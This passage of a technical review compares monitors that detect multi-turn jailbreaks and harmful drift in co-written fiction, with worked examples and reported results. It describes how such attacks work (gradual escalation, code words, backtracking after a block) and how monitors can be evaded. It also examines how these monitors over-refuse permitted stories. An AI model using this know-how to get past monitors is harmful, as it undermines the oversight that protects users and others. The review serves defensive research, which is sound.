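| 10 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.30 | 1.25 |

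With a turn threshold of 0.7, the maximum flags neither story, and by the proof above, no weighted average can either. CUSUM flags the drifting story at turn 9, one turn before the closure turn, but it also flags the horror story at turn 7.

Lowering the threshold for the average wouldn't help, because the horror story has the higher average, at 0.355 against 0.325. Its average is still higher if the weights rise steadily until the last turn counts double. The maximum ranks the two stories correctly, but only at turn 10 and by a margin of only 0.05.

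Peak plus accumulation, applied to the same scores with a single category, blocks both stories at turn 3. The rule counts every score above 0 as a match, which makes sense for phrase matching but not for a classifier that rarely gives an exact 0. If only scores above 0.25 count, the rule blocks the drifting story at turn 6 but still blocks the horror story at turn 3.

Different settings can separate this particular pair. With an allowance of 0.40 and an alarm at 0.20, CUSUM flags only the drifting story, at turn 10. But a permitted horror story that scored 0.10 higher on every turn would then set off the alarm at turn 4. A service could set a separate allowance for each genre, but a user could then get a higher allowance just by calling the story horror.

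If the turn scores mostly measure how dark a story is, adding them up gives a more reliable measure of sustained darkness but doesn't detect prohibited content. For CUSUM to reliably separate these two stories, the turn scores would have to measure something closer to what the policy prohibits, such as how much of a working procedure the reader has learned. Mishra and colleagues' results also suggest that the signal matters more than the method of combining scores. On conversations of equal length, their drift signal had an AUROC of 0.553 using the maximum and 0.538 using a sliding window, both close to chance.

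### How the phrase-based detector performed

Corll tested peak plus accumulation on 588 attacks and 10,066 permitted conversations. The method caught 534 of the attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and flagged 121 of the permitted conversations, a false positive rate of 1.20%. Of the conversations it flagged, 81.5% were attacks. This share would be lower on a service where attacks are rarer.

The recall is hard to apply to real users because all but nine of the attacks were assembled from sentences in single-message jailbreaks, which Corll had sorted into the detector's own phrase categories. The test therefore shows mainly that the formula adds up suspicious phrases as intended. When Corll raised the weight on the share of matching turns from 0.375 to 0.400, recall jumped from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a group of attacks in which every turn scored 0.3 all reached a combined score of 0.7. Real conversations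 are unlikely to have such uniform scores. Corll also describes separate data for tuning and for the final test, but gives the same conversation counts and results for both, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

Recall was 0% on two other datasets, one of gradual escalation and one of social engineering. Corll left them out of the main results because phrase matching can't detect attacks written in innocuous language. The Ines story would probably go undetected too. None of its requests resembles an attempt to override the model's rules, so every turn would score 0 and the formula would have nothing to accumulate.

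The false alarms came from conversations that resemble ordinary co-writing. Some were role-plays in which the user assigned the model a character, others were creative writing with authority figures, and others discussed what AI systems can do. Corll attributes these errors to the phrase patterns, not the formula. That is fair, but the formula can make them worse. A user who gives stage directions in every message may match a pattern repeatedly, and the formula counts that persistence as further evidence of an attack.

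The rate of 1.20% probably understates the problem for dark fiction. Nearly all the permitted conversations came from WildChat, and Corll used only those with no turn marked as toxic. The same filter would have removed more than a third of the fiction conversations that Gupta and colleagues studied.

### THRD and semantic judgments

A language model can judge what a message means, so it could give the Ines story a score above 0 without any suspicious phrases. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built a defence that accumulates such judgments. It needs no training, because each judgment comes from a prompt to an existing model. THRD has four modules:

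- **The Turn-level Risk Assessor** rates the user's latest message from 1 to 5.
- **The Historical Context Analyzer** reads the conversation in order and judges it safe or unsafe. It considers the form of the conversation (including whether it is a role-play), how the sensitivity of the topics has changed, and whether the earlier turns look like steps toward a harmful goal.
- **The Response Evaluator** judges whether the reply the model has just sent could help someone cause harm. To save time, it runs only in certain cases, such as when the latest message has a medium rating or the conversation is already long.
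- **The Decision Module** combines these judgments into a score and decides how the model should respond.

Let $R_i$ be the rating of the message at turn $i$. Let $H_{i-1}$ equal a constant $\gamma$ if the Historical Context Analyzer judged the conversation unsafe at the previous turn, and 0 otherwise. Let $P_{i-1}$ equal $\gamma$ if the Response Evaluator found that the previous reply might help someone cause harm, and 0 otherwise. The score is

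$$F_i = R_i + \left(1 - \frac{R_i - 1}{4}\right)\sqrt{\alpha H_{i-1}^2 + \beta P_{i-1}^2}.$$

The factor in brackets gives the history full weight when the latest message looks harmless ($R_i = 1$) and no weight when it already has the worst rating ($R_i = 5$). THRD adds a fixed penalty if $F_{i-2} \leq F_{i-1} \leq F_i$. Ma and colleagues describe this as a penalty for rising risk, but the condition as written also holds when scores stay level, so a story that was equally grim for three turns would also receive the penalty.

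If the final score is at most 2.0, the model writes normally. Between 2.0 and 3.5, it writes under extra safety instructions, and above 3.5 it refuses. After one refusal, THRD refuses every later request in the conversation without evaluating it.

This example applies the formula to the Ines story, with invented settings of $\gamma = 3$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$. At turn 9, the user asks for the scene in which the nephew begs Ines to give up her plan. The message is rated 2, which alone would lead to a normal reply. But suppose that after turn 8 the Historical Context Analyzer classified the conversation as unsafe, and the Response Evaluator flagged Ines's explanation of the dangers as something that might help a poisoner. The square root is then 3, and the score is $2 + 0.75 \times 3 = 4.25$. The model refuses to write the nephew's scene, although it is harmless, and because the refusal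 is permanent, it also refuses to write the notebook page at turn 10.

In the benign version of the story, where the landlord dies offstage, a message with the same rating would be allowed if both judgments were favourable. The formula relies on the model behind the Historical Context Analyzer to tell a murder plot from instructions for poisoning someone, and nobody has tested THRD on fiction.

Ma and colleagues tested THRD with two small, older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, against two automated multi-turn attacks, X-Teaming and Tempest. The attacks succeeded on 73% to 100% of tasks without a defence and on 0.2% to 4.0% with THRD. Two single-message defences, applied separately at each turn, did nearly as well against Tempest, but X-Teaming still succeeded on 17% to 86% of tasks against them. So the benefit of using the conversation history depended heavily on the attack. Neither attack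 was designed to get around THRD, and Ma and colleagues expect that attacks aimed at its prompts or scoring could be more successful.

To see which parts mattered, they removed them in turn and repeated the X-Teaming attack on the Llama model.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7 |
| Full THRD | 1.6 |
| Without permanent refusal | 5.2 |
| Without the Response Evaluator | 17.1 |
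| Without the Turn-level Risk Assessor | 25.4 |
| Without the Historical Context Analyzer | 26.1 |
| Without the evaluator and the analyzer | 33.3 |

All three judgments contribute substantially. The exact formula seems to matter much less, because seven ways of combining the judgments all kept Tempest's success rate below 2%. Permanent refusal adds only 3.6 percentage points of protection, and in co-writing it could end a novel over one misread scene. A fiction service would probably do better without it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too conservative outside security-critical settings.

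Their test of false alarms doesn't show how often this would happen. They used XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. THRD raised the share of refusals from 9.6% to 12.4% on the Qwen model and from 16.0% to 18.8% on the Llama model. But each question stood alone, so the Historical Context Analyzer was never tested on a long permitted conversation, and there were no later turns for the permanent refusal to affect.

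The attacks were also much quicker than most drift in fiction. X-Teaming conversations had at most seven turns, and THRD first refused at turn 1 or 2 in 74% of cases on the Qwen model and 91% on the Llama model. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that attacks spread over longer conversations would be harder to catch.

It is unclear how much THRD uses the order of the turns. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the history before the analyzer read it, Tempest's success rate rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. These differences are tiny, though the researchers regard them as confirmation that order matters. In SafeDream, by contrast, shuffling the turns reduced the AUROC from 0.908 to 0.633, possibly because its network had learned from conversations in their proper order, whereas a language model can still recognise the ingredients of a poisoning procedure when they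 appear out of order.

THRD took about 15 seconds per turn with the Qwen model and 22 with the Llama model on a single consumer graphics card, mostly because the analyzer rereads the conversation each time. The formula uses the analyzer's and evaluator's judgments from the previous turn, so a co-writing service could hide much of this delay by running both while the user reads the latest reply. Only the Turn-level Risk Assessor's three to four seconds would then delay the next reply. Using the previous turn's judgments also means that THRD never checks a reply before the user sees it. If the notebook page were the first suspicious content, the user would already have the procedure when the Response Evaluator flagged it.

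## Models trained to judge the whole conversation

THRD and the formulas before it use hand-written combining rules. A developer can instead train a model on labelled conversations to learn how earlier turns change the meaning of later ones. Training takes more data and often more computation, so it is worth measuring how much the earlier turns improve a detector's decisions, most directly by running the same detector with and without them.

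### The same detector with and without the earlier turns

Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, made this comparison with a detector called JDPI (Jailbreak Detection with Prototype Inference). They fine-tuned a sentence encoder on labelled examples until harmful texts had embeddings close to one another and far from those of harmless texts. They then grouped each class into clusters and stored the centre of each cluster as a *prototype*. To score a new text, JDPI measures the cosine distance from its embedding to the nearest harmful prototype, $d_h$, and to the nearest harmless one, $d_b$:

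$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}}$$

The constant $T$ controls how sharply the score responds to a difference between the distances. With $T = 0.5$, a text at a distance of 0.2 from the harmful side and 0.6 from the harmless side scores 0.69.

The test set had 896 conversations, 568 of them attacks. The attacks replace sensitive words with code words and spread the instructions over several messages, much as the Ines story does with its colours. After each user message, JDPI scored either that message alone or all the user's messages so far. Qiu and Li counted a conversation as flagged if any of its scores passed the threshold.

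| Text scored at each turn | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current user message | 77.2 | 93.7 | 51.2 |
| All user messages so far | 89.3 | 95.8 | 22.0 |

Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. With the conversation history, JDPI wrongly flagged 72 of the 328 permitted conversations instead of 168, while missed attacks fell only from 36 to 24. Earlier messages apparently helped most by showing that an alarming message had a harmless purpose.

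The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Qiu and Li set the threshold using complete prompts, each containing the whole request in one message. This favoured the accumulated history, which resembles a complete prompt more than a single short message does. A threshold chosen for single messages might have narrowed the gap.

They also repeated the comparison at earlier stages of training. At the earliest stage, JDPI flagged every conversation with either input. At each of the five later stages, the history raised its accuracy by 9 to 13 points and lowered its false positive rate. An ordinary classifier built on the same embeddings flagged every conversation with either input at five of the six stages. At the remaining stage, the history cut its false positive rate from 80% to 30%.

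JDPI reads only the user's side of the conversation, which would be a serious limitation in co-writing. In the Ines story, the user asks for a scene in which Ines tells her nephew what the jars hold, but the answer is in the model's reply. The accumulated user messages would include the request for the notebook page but not the key to its colours.

### Why a 22% false positive rate is too high

If every alarm interrupted the story, a false positive rate of 22% would make a fiction service close to unusable. A writer who finished ten permitted stories would have about a 92% chance of at least one interruption, assuming each story carried the same independent risk. If 100 of 10,000 stories broke the rules, the detector would flag about 96 of those and about 2,170 of the permitted ones at the rates in the table, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

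JDPI would probably flag permitted dark fiction more often than the average permitted conversation. The permitted conversations in the test included 168 ordinary ones and 160 that used harmful or toxic vocabulary for a harmless purpose. When JDPI saw the conversation history, it flagged none of the ordinary conversations but 45% of the others, down from 75% when it saw only single messages. In the collection that Gupta and colleagues studied, a filter had labelled at least one turn toxic in 35% of fiction conversations. If JDPI flagged 45% of those and none of the rest, it would interrupt nearly one fiction conversation in six.

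Checking at every turn produces more false positives, as it does with the maximum turn score. When JDPI judged each complete prompt once, its false positive rate was 11%, half the rate in the turn-by-turn test, but its recall was also lower, at 90%.

### A language model that reads the full transcript

The simplest way to use the history is to give a language model the content rules and the whole transcript and ask for a verdict. A capable model can do this without further training.

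In one test by Mishra and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini read the full transcripts of 240 conversations and separated the violating ones from the rest perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. It took one to three seconds and cost about $0.0003 per conversation. The perfect score probably reflects an easy test. The conversations were the short, template-based ones from their first benchmark, and on a larger and more varied test by Hu and colleagues, the much more capable Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% of the attacks and flagged 5.8% of the permitted conversations.

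The cost rises quickly with the length of the story, because the monitor has to read everything again at each turn. If every turn adds $n$ tokens, checking all $T$ turns means reading

$$n(1 + 2 + \dots + T) = \frac{nT(T+1)}{2}$$

tokens. A story with fifty turns of 500 tokens contains 25,000 tokens, but the monitor reads 637,500. At the input price that Mishra and colleagues give for GPT-4o-mini, $0.15 per million tokens, this comes to about ten cents per story. A developer can lower the cost by storing the model's intermediate results for text it has already processed, or by checking only every few turns.

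Reading more of the conversation doesn't always help. Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, gave four language models either the full conversation or its last five turns. They compared *F1* scores, which combine recall $R$ with *precision* $P$, the share of flagged conversations that really are violations:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

None of the four did better with the full conversation. Llama Guard 4's score fell from 0.51 to 0.42, and GPT-5 nano's fell from 0.65 to 0.58. Albrethsen and colleagues suggest that harmless turns dilute the evidence of an attack, and Sheta and Masoudi suggested the same for their gradient signal. So although JDPI improved with the conversation history, another detector may not, especially if it wasn't trained to use it.

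A developer can also ask the writing model to judge the conversation, since it already has the story in its input. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) tested a system prompt for this in *TRACE*, adapted from an earlier method called Self-Reminder. The prompt tells the model to consider what the user is trying to achieve across all turns and whether the conversation is moving gradually toward harm. The model must also consider whether earlier framing, such as a fictional setting, makes the current request more dangerous, and whether the user has repackaged a refused request. The prompt tells it to decline if the overall direction is harmful, but not just because a topic is sensitive.

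The prompt requires only some extra input tokens, but it sharply increased refusals. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks fell from 74.9% to 44.0%. The share of harmless but sensitive requests that the model answered in full fell by a similar amount, from 93.0% to 61.1%.

The instructions about the conversation may not have caused the extra refusals, because each harmless request stood alone and had no history to consider. The method also puts a general reminder to be responsible before and after every user message, and Miah and colleagues tested the instructions and the reminder only together. A fiction service could try the system prompt alone, preferably on a more capable model, but would have to measure both errors again.

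### Recurrent networks that carry a memory

A *recurrent network* avoids rereading the conversation. It keeps a fixed-size list of numbers as its memory and updates the list with each new message, so the hundredth turn takes no more work than the second. DeepContext, which comes from the security vendor Highflame, works this way:

1. A small language encoder turns the latest user message into a vector $e_t$, with more weight on the words that matter for safety.
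2. A *gated recurrent unit* (GRU) uses this vector to compute a proposed new memory $\tilde{h}_t$ and a gate $z_t$ with values between 0 and 1. It then moves each entry of the old memory toward the proposal, by the fraction that the gate sets:

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + z_t \odot (\tilde{h}_t - h_{t-1})$$

3. A classifier receives both the updated memory and $e_t$, and outputs the probability of an attack. Because it receives $e_t$ directly, it can respond to an openly harmful message even if the earlier conversation was innocent.

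The gate determines how fast the network's memory fades. Suppose one entry in the memory has risen to 0.60 by turn 8 of the Ines story. The nephew's plea at turn 9 contains nothing suspicious, so the proposed value is 0. With a gate of 0.1, the entry falls only to 0.54. But after twenty such turns it would fall to $0.60 \times 0.9^{20} \approx 0.07$, leaving almost no trace of the jars. Training can produce smaller gates, but only if a longer memory improves accuracy on the training examples.

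Albrethsen and colleagues tested DeepContext on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 permitted conversations. The table compares it with some of the other detectors. Where they tried two lengths of conversation history, the table shows the better result.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Time per turn (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 19 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 4 |
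| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 125 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 317 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 43 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 77 |

DeepContext needs only 2 GB of graphics memory, and it can also run without a graphics card, taking about half a second per turn. The other speeds are only a rough guide because the paper gives 125 milliseconds for Granite Guardian in one place and 1,430 milliseconds in another.

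DeepContext's recall and precision imply a false positive rate of about 3.5%. That is far below JDPI's, but the permitted conversations were easier. They were general chats, function calls and instruction-following tasks, with no group chosen for its dark vocabulary. Their median length was four turns, compared with seven for the attacks, so length alone could have helped a detector tell them apart. DeepContext also had an advantage over the open models because its training data included other conversations from three of the test's sources. Highflame has a commercial interest in the result, and an independent test on conversations of equal length would be more convincing.

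Mishra and colleagues' CRA-Net also uses a GRU, but instead of text it takes eight numbers at each turn: distance from the opening, the sensitive-detail score, the refusal trend, the length of the reply, the turn number, the count of newly mentioned entities, the probability of a refusal, and a score from an ordinary turn-level filter. The network takes about 0.2 milliseconds to process an eight-turn conversation. Almost all the computation goes into producing the text signals it takes as input.

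During training, every turn gets the label of the whole conversation, and errors on later turns count more. To stop CRA-Net from using length as a shortcut, Mishra and colleagues also added a second output that predicts the turn number from the memory, and trained the memory to make that prediction fail.

On the 240 template-based conversations, CRA-Net had an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.598 for the weighted sum of the three text signals. At a threshold meant to give 90% recall, it flagged about 1% of the permitted conversations. Without the protection against length, the AUROC fell to 0.881 and the false positive rate rose to 45%. This is puzzling because all the conversations had the same number of user turns, so the network could not have used length to tell them apart. Chance variation between training runs may explain part of the difference. Mishra and colleagues also tested the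 network on attacks written by people. Its AUROC was 0.919, and a variant trained to ignore the type of violation had an AUROC of 0.929.

### A transformer with two levels

Hu and colleagues at Zscaler, another security vendor, developed a detector that compares messages directly with one another instead of compressing the earlier ones into one memory. It is a *transformer*, a network built around *attention*, in which each item draws information from the others according to learned weights.

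The lower level encodes each message separately, producing one vector that summarizes the message and one for each token. The upper level applies attention across the summaries, which can reveal that a late request returns to something the model refused earlier. It can also attend to individual tokens in any message when a summary omits an important detail. A final layer outputs the probability of a jailbreak.

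The two levels greatly reduce computation. The detector accepts up to 24 messages of 256 tokens, or 6,144 tokens. A transformer that read them as one text would compare every token with every other, which takes $6{,}144^2 \approx 37.7$ million comparisons per layer. Encoding the messages separately takes $24 \times 256^2 \approx 1.6$ million, and the upper level adds only about 0.15 million per layer. A service could also store the encodings of old messages and encode only the new one. Hu and colleagues don't report a running time.

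Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others. It had an F1 of 0.94 and flagged 2.8% of the permitted conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest competitor, had an F1 of 0.87 and flagged 5.8%. The comparison favours the detector because it was trained on the same types of attack and on permitted chats from several of the same collections, although the researchers removed duplicates. Still, it shows that a detector with 278 million parameters in its encoder can beat a large general model on attacks like those it was trained on.

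To measure the value of the upper level, Hu and colleagues removed parts of it and trained the detector again.

| How the upper level combines messages | Recall (%) | False positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to summaries and tokens | 92.1 | 2.8 |
| Attention to summaries only | 90.8 | 5.1 |
| Attention to tokens only | 78.3 | 3.0 |
| Simple average of the summaries | 75.6 | 4.6 |

All four versions received the same messages, but the simple average missed about three times as many attacks as the full model. This is some of the best evidence that a detector benefits from learning how turns relate to one another, as well as from receiving them as input.

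The length limits would be a serious problem for co-writing. The 24-message limit covers about twelve turns, because user messages and replies count separately. In the family saga, the character's age would have dropped out of the detector's input long before the sexual scene at turn 60. The 256-token limit is roughly 190 words, so most of a long scene would be missing too. The detector also leaves out the model's final reply. At turn 10 of the Ines story, its input would include the request for the notebook page but not the page itself, so it could not distinguish exact figures from figures blurred by damp.

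A service could raise these limits and include the draft reply, but it would have to retrain the detector and accept a higher cost.

### Moderators that reason in writing

The recurrent and two-level models output a probability without an explanation. Other systems write out their reasoning about the conversation before deciding, which takes longer but lets a human reviewer check that reasoning.

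*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a moderator, called STREAM. Human annotators read 2,177 attack dialogues and labelled any harmful intent in each turn, along with its category and severity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then wrote an explanation for each label, and Kuo and colleagues used the explanations to fine-tune a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. When STREAM detects a risk, it adds a warning to the user's message, and the writing model decides how to respond.

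With GPT-4.1 as the writing model, STREAM reduced the average success rate of three attacks from 83.3% to 40.7%. The paper's headline figure of 51.2% is the relative reduction. The effect varied widely by attack. Crescendo's success rate fell from 88% to 18%, but X-Teaming's fell only from 100% to 90%. Without training on the labelled dialogues, the same small model barely helped.

Kuo and colleagues don't report how often STREAM warns about permitted conversations. GPT-4.1's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 91.3% to 87.2% with STREAM, possibly because STREAM warned about some exam questions. The annotators also knew the attacker's goal from the start, so they could recognise an innocent-looking early turn as preparation, which a monitor often can't do during a live story. A moderator trained on their labels may therefore warn too early.

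TRACE, the main system that Miah and colleagues developed, is not a separate monitor. They trained the writing model itself to produce a hidden assessment before each reply, in four steps:

1. It lists any of eleven manipulation cues, such as gradual escalation, task splitting or an appeal to authority, and identifies the turns where they occur.
2. It makes the best case for a harmless reading of the conversation and the best case for a hostile one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10.
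3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It answers normally at 1 or 2, gives limited help at 3, and declines at 4 or 5.

The boundary between scores of 3 and 4 resembles the idea of a closure turn. A conversation gets a 3 if its direction looks harmful but a natural answer to the latest message would not require harmful content, and a 4 if that answer would require it. Under this rule, the nephew's plea at turn 9 should score no more than 3 and the notebook page should score 4.

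Miah and colleagues trained TRACE on 4,000 attack conversations, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 that were sensitive but permitted. They fine-tuned the model on assessments written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then improved it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Refusing a harmless request received the same maximum penalty as giving a harmful answer.

This seems to have worked well on the tests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate of the seven attacks fell from 74.9% to 14.5%, while the model still answered 93.3% of harmless but sensitive requests in full. STAIR, a reasoning defence trained on single messages, allowed 31.4% of the attacks and answered only 53.1% of the harmless requests. The same training reduced attack success on Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%. However, the harmless requests were again single messages, so the 93.3% doesn't measure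 how TRACE would treat a long permitted story.

Fiction is a particular concern because one of the eleven cues is an explicit fictional or role-play frame. A co-written story would match this cue from its first turn, and an ordinary thriller might also look like gradual escalation. Under TRACE's instructions, however, the number of cues should not determine the score.

Two of the paper's examples are encouraging. TRACE helped a composer with music for an erotic film, a request that STAIR refused. TRACE also declined to complete a film script that needed working instructions for poisoning pets, while STAIR supplied them. But two examples are too few to establish a false positive rate for fiction.

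The written assessment also delays the story. It averages 251 tokens per turn in ordinary conversations and 687 when TRACE declines. At 50 tokens per second, the writer would wait about 5 seconds longer for a normal reply and 14 seconds longer for a refusal. Kuo and colleagues give no running time for STREAM.

### How much fiction the systems have seen

None of these systems has documented training or test data that includes extended co-written fiction as a category. The table lists the closest material.

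| System | Closest material in training | Closest material in testing |
|---|---|---|
| JDPI | Harmful vocabulary used for harmless purposes | The same |
| DeepContext | 20,823 dialogues from Hollywood scripts | None listed |
| CRA-Net | Short template-based role-play in a later version | The same |
| Two-level transformer | Fictional framing as a type of attack, and general chats | General chats and attacks using personas |
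| STREAM | None described | None described |
| TRACE | Fictional framing in attacks, and general chats | Fictional framing in attacks |

The general chats probably include some stories. Hu et al. and Miah et al. both used WildChat, but neither paper reports how many conversations were fiction or how well its detector performed on them. DeepContext's film dialogues may have trained it not to flag characters who threaten and lie, but they are finished scripts, with no user asking for one more revision or a slightly darker scene. Much of DeepContext's training data is proprietary, so it may include fiction that Albrethsen et al. don't list.

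A model can learn to treat fiction itself as suspicious if its training data presents fiction mainly as a disguise for harmful requests. In the training data for the two-level transformer, 24,392 of the 48,339 jailbreaks belong to a category that includes fictional scenarios. A detector trained on such data could do well on a jailbreak benchmark and still flag many permitted stories, unless the permitted examples include enough fiction to correct the association.

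A detector can perform badly on unfamiliar text. When Qiu and Li applied the version of JDPI trained on coded multi-turn attacks to three other datasets, its accuracy was between 61% and 67%. Those datasets were still about harmful requests to a chat model, and a long co-written novel would differ much more from the training data.

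## When to step in and what to do to the story

A monitor's score matters only if it changes what happens next in the story. The developer must decide at which turn the monitor should act and what it should do. These decisions depend on each other, because mistakenly nudging the plot disrupts a writer much less than mistakenly ending the conversation.

### Timing as a stopping problem

Shen and colleagues treat timing as a *stopping problem*, in which a monitor follows a sequence and has to choose when to end it. At each turn, their monitor either passes the drafted reply or blocks it, and a block ends the conversation. Let $\eta$ be the turn at which the monitor blocks, with $\eta = \infty$ if it never does, and let $t^*$ be the closure turn, when delivering the reply would complete the harm. One conversation is then worth

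$$V = \begin{cases} u_{\text{ben}} & \text{permitted, never blocked} \\ -c_{\text{fp}} & \text{permitted, blocked} \\ u_{\text{hit}} & \text{violating, } \eta = t^* \\ -c_{\text{early}}\,(1 - \phi) & \text{violating, } \eta < t^* \\ -c_{\text{miss}} & \text{violating, } \eta > t^* \end{cases}$$

The objective is the average of $V$ over all conversations. It rewards a monitor for leaving permitted conversations alone and for blocking exactly at the closure turn, and it penalises false alarms, misses and early blocks. The function $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the penalty for an early block close to the closure turn. Shen and colleagues use $\phi = \eta/t^*$, $\phi = (\eta/t^*)^2$ and $\phi = 0$, which gives no credit for coming close.

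In an invented thriller of eight turns, a sacked engineer decides at turn 3 to sabotage his old employer. At turn 6, the model drafts a page of his notes that contains working malware, so $t^* = 6$. His sister finds the notes at turn 7, and he destroys his laptop at turn 8. The table shows the scores of three monitors on this story. The penalty for a miss is 20, and every other reward and penalty is 1.

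| Monitor | Blocks at turn | $\phi = 0$ | $\phi = \eta/t^*$ | $\phi = (\eta/t^*)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.75 |
| Exact | 6 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Late | 7 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

On this story alone, the early monitor does far better than the late one, but it would also block a benign version with the same first five turns, in which the sister bursts in at turn 6 before anyone can read the code. The two versions are still identical at turn 3, when the early monitor steps in. Suppose the other two monitors let the benign version finish. If one story in 100 is the violating version, the average values with $\phi = \eta/t^*$ are 1 for the exact monitor, 0.79 for the late one and about −1 for the early one. The early monitor has a higher average than the late one only if a miss is weighted more than about 199 times as heavily as a false alarm. A developer might well accept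 that ratio for sexual content involving minors, but probably not for gore.

The objective fits some stories badly. A block at turn 7 scores the same as no block at all. That makes sense if the user already has the malware, but in a war story that has just become too graphic, stopping the next scene would still help somewhat. The credit for early blocks is also proportional, so blocking at turn 54 of a story that closes at turn 60 earns the same 0.9 as blocking at turn 9 of one that closes at turn 10, even though the first writer loses six permitted turns and the second loses only one.

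### TurnGate

TurnGate, the monitor that Shen and colleagues built around this objective, reads the drafted reply as well as the conversation, because the user's messages alone aren't enough to tell whether a turn completes the harm. But the service must hold back the whole reply until the check finishes, whereas many chat interfaces show text as the model writes it.

Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on simulated conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. The model first learned from examples labelled "pass" or "block" at every turn, with more weight on turns where a mistake would be more serious. They then used reinforcement learning with a separate reward for each turn. The model earned a reward for passing a turn before closure and received the penalty for a miss if it passed the closure turn. The reward for a block depended on its timing, as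 in the objective.

The table compares TurnGate with other monitors on conversations that Shen and colleagues held back from training. All figures are percentages. The first column covers permitted conversations, and the other three cover violating ones.

| Monitor | Wrongly blocked | Blocked at closure | Blocked early | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 16.6 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 17.7 |
| First training stage only | 16.0 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
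| Same base model, one label per conversation | 39.1 | 28.2 | 62.9 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.2, reads replies | 17.4 | 13.9 | 7.3 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.2, reads only user messages | 35.2 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 |

TurnGate stopped 82% of the violating conversations, but half of those blocks came too early, on average a little under halfway to the closure turn. Reinforcement learning cut misses by 20 points, but about two-thirds of that gain came from extra early blocks rather than better timing. The false positive rate was 16.6%, and at that rate TurnGate would end about one permitted story in six. The permitted conversations were deliberately difficult, with the same technical vocabulary as the violating ones, so the rate might be lower for ordinary romances, though perhaps not for techno-thrillers.

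The row for conversation-level labels shows that a monitor learns to block almost from the start when its training data labels a whole conversation as harmful without marking where the harm occurs. The two GPT-5.2 rows are weaker evidence about the value of reading replies, because the prompts also differed. The version that read only user messages missed far fewer violations, but it was prompted to judge the purpose of all the requests together, while the other was prompted to judge whether the latest exchange produced harmful content.

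Shen and colleagues also tested TurnGate against a live attacker that could return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block and try another route. The attacker succeeded on 26% of goals in the first round of five attempts, and on just under 68% within five rounds. Against the best-performing alternative, it succeeded on about 77% within five rounds. Users of a co-writing service can backtrack in the same way if they can edit old messages and regenerate replies, so a block that removes only the latest reply may just delay a persistent user.

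TurnGate does not transfer easily to new subjects. When Shen and colleagues trained it on cybersecurity and tested it on chemistry, it missed 41% of violations and blocked 26% of permitted conversations. A version trained on chemistry missed 12% and blocked 3%. Fiction probably differs more from both subjects than they differ from each other, so a fiction service would need its own training data.

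### TrajSafe

TurnGate can only pass or block, and Shen and colleagues suggest adding redaction, safe alternatives and clarifying questions. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, present a monitor with a wider choice of actions. Their monitor, TrajSafe, reads the conversation up to the latest user message and can give the writing model a private instruction before it replies. It has twelve actions in five families:

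- **Engage:** let the model answer normally, or have it add a safety fact or caveat.
- **Probe:** ask what the request means, who the user is and what they are authorised to do, or where the conversation is heading.
- **Shape:** answer in general terms, give only the safe part, or explain how a risk works instead of how to carry it out.
- **Divert:** suggest a safer goal, pass the request to a specialist, or refuse while offering related help.
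- **Hard refuse:** decline briefly, without an alternative.

Guo and colleagues trained TrajSafe from a model with 3 billion parameters. During training, they generated alternative interventions at the same point in a conversation and compared where each one led. The reward was

$$R = 0.5\,(1 - h) + 0.5\,s,$$

where $h$ is a classifier's rating of how harmful the conversation was and $s$ measures restraint. In a permitted conversation, $s$ is 1 if the monitor stays silent. A single intervention in five turns lowers it to $0.3 \times \frac{4}{5} = 0.24$. In a violating conversation, one or two interventions earn the full $s = 1$, no intervention earns 0, and each one beyond the second costs 0.3.

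A limit of two interventions suits short conversations but would need adjusting for a novel of sixty turns. The reward for restraint also ignores timing, so a monitor that steps in at turns 1 and 2 gets the same reward as one that waits until turns 4 and 5.

Guo and colleagues tested TrajSafe on HarmAmp, their benchmark of scenarios in which a model's help over several turns would let a user do more harm than they could alone. A simulated user followed a plan of about four steps. The table gives the share of violating conversations in which the model produced harmful content and the share of permitted ones in which it refused unnecessarily. The middle two columns show results for gpt-oss-safeguard, the ordinary classifier that reduced harm the most, set to check user messages.

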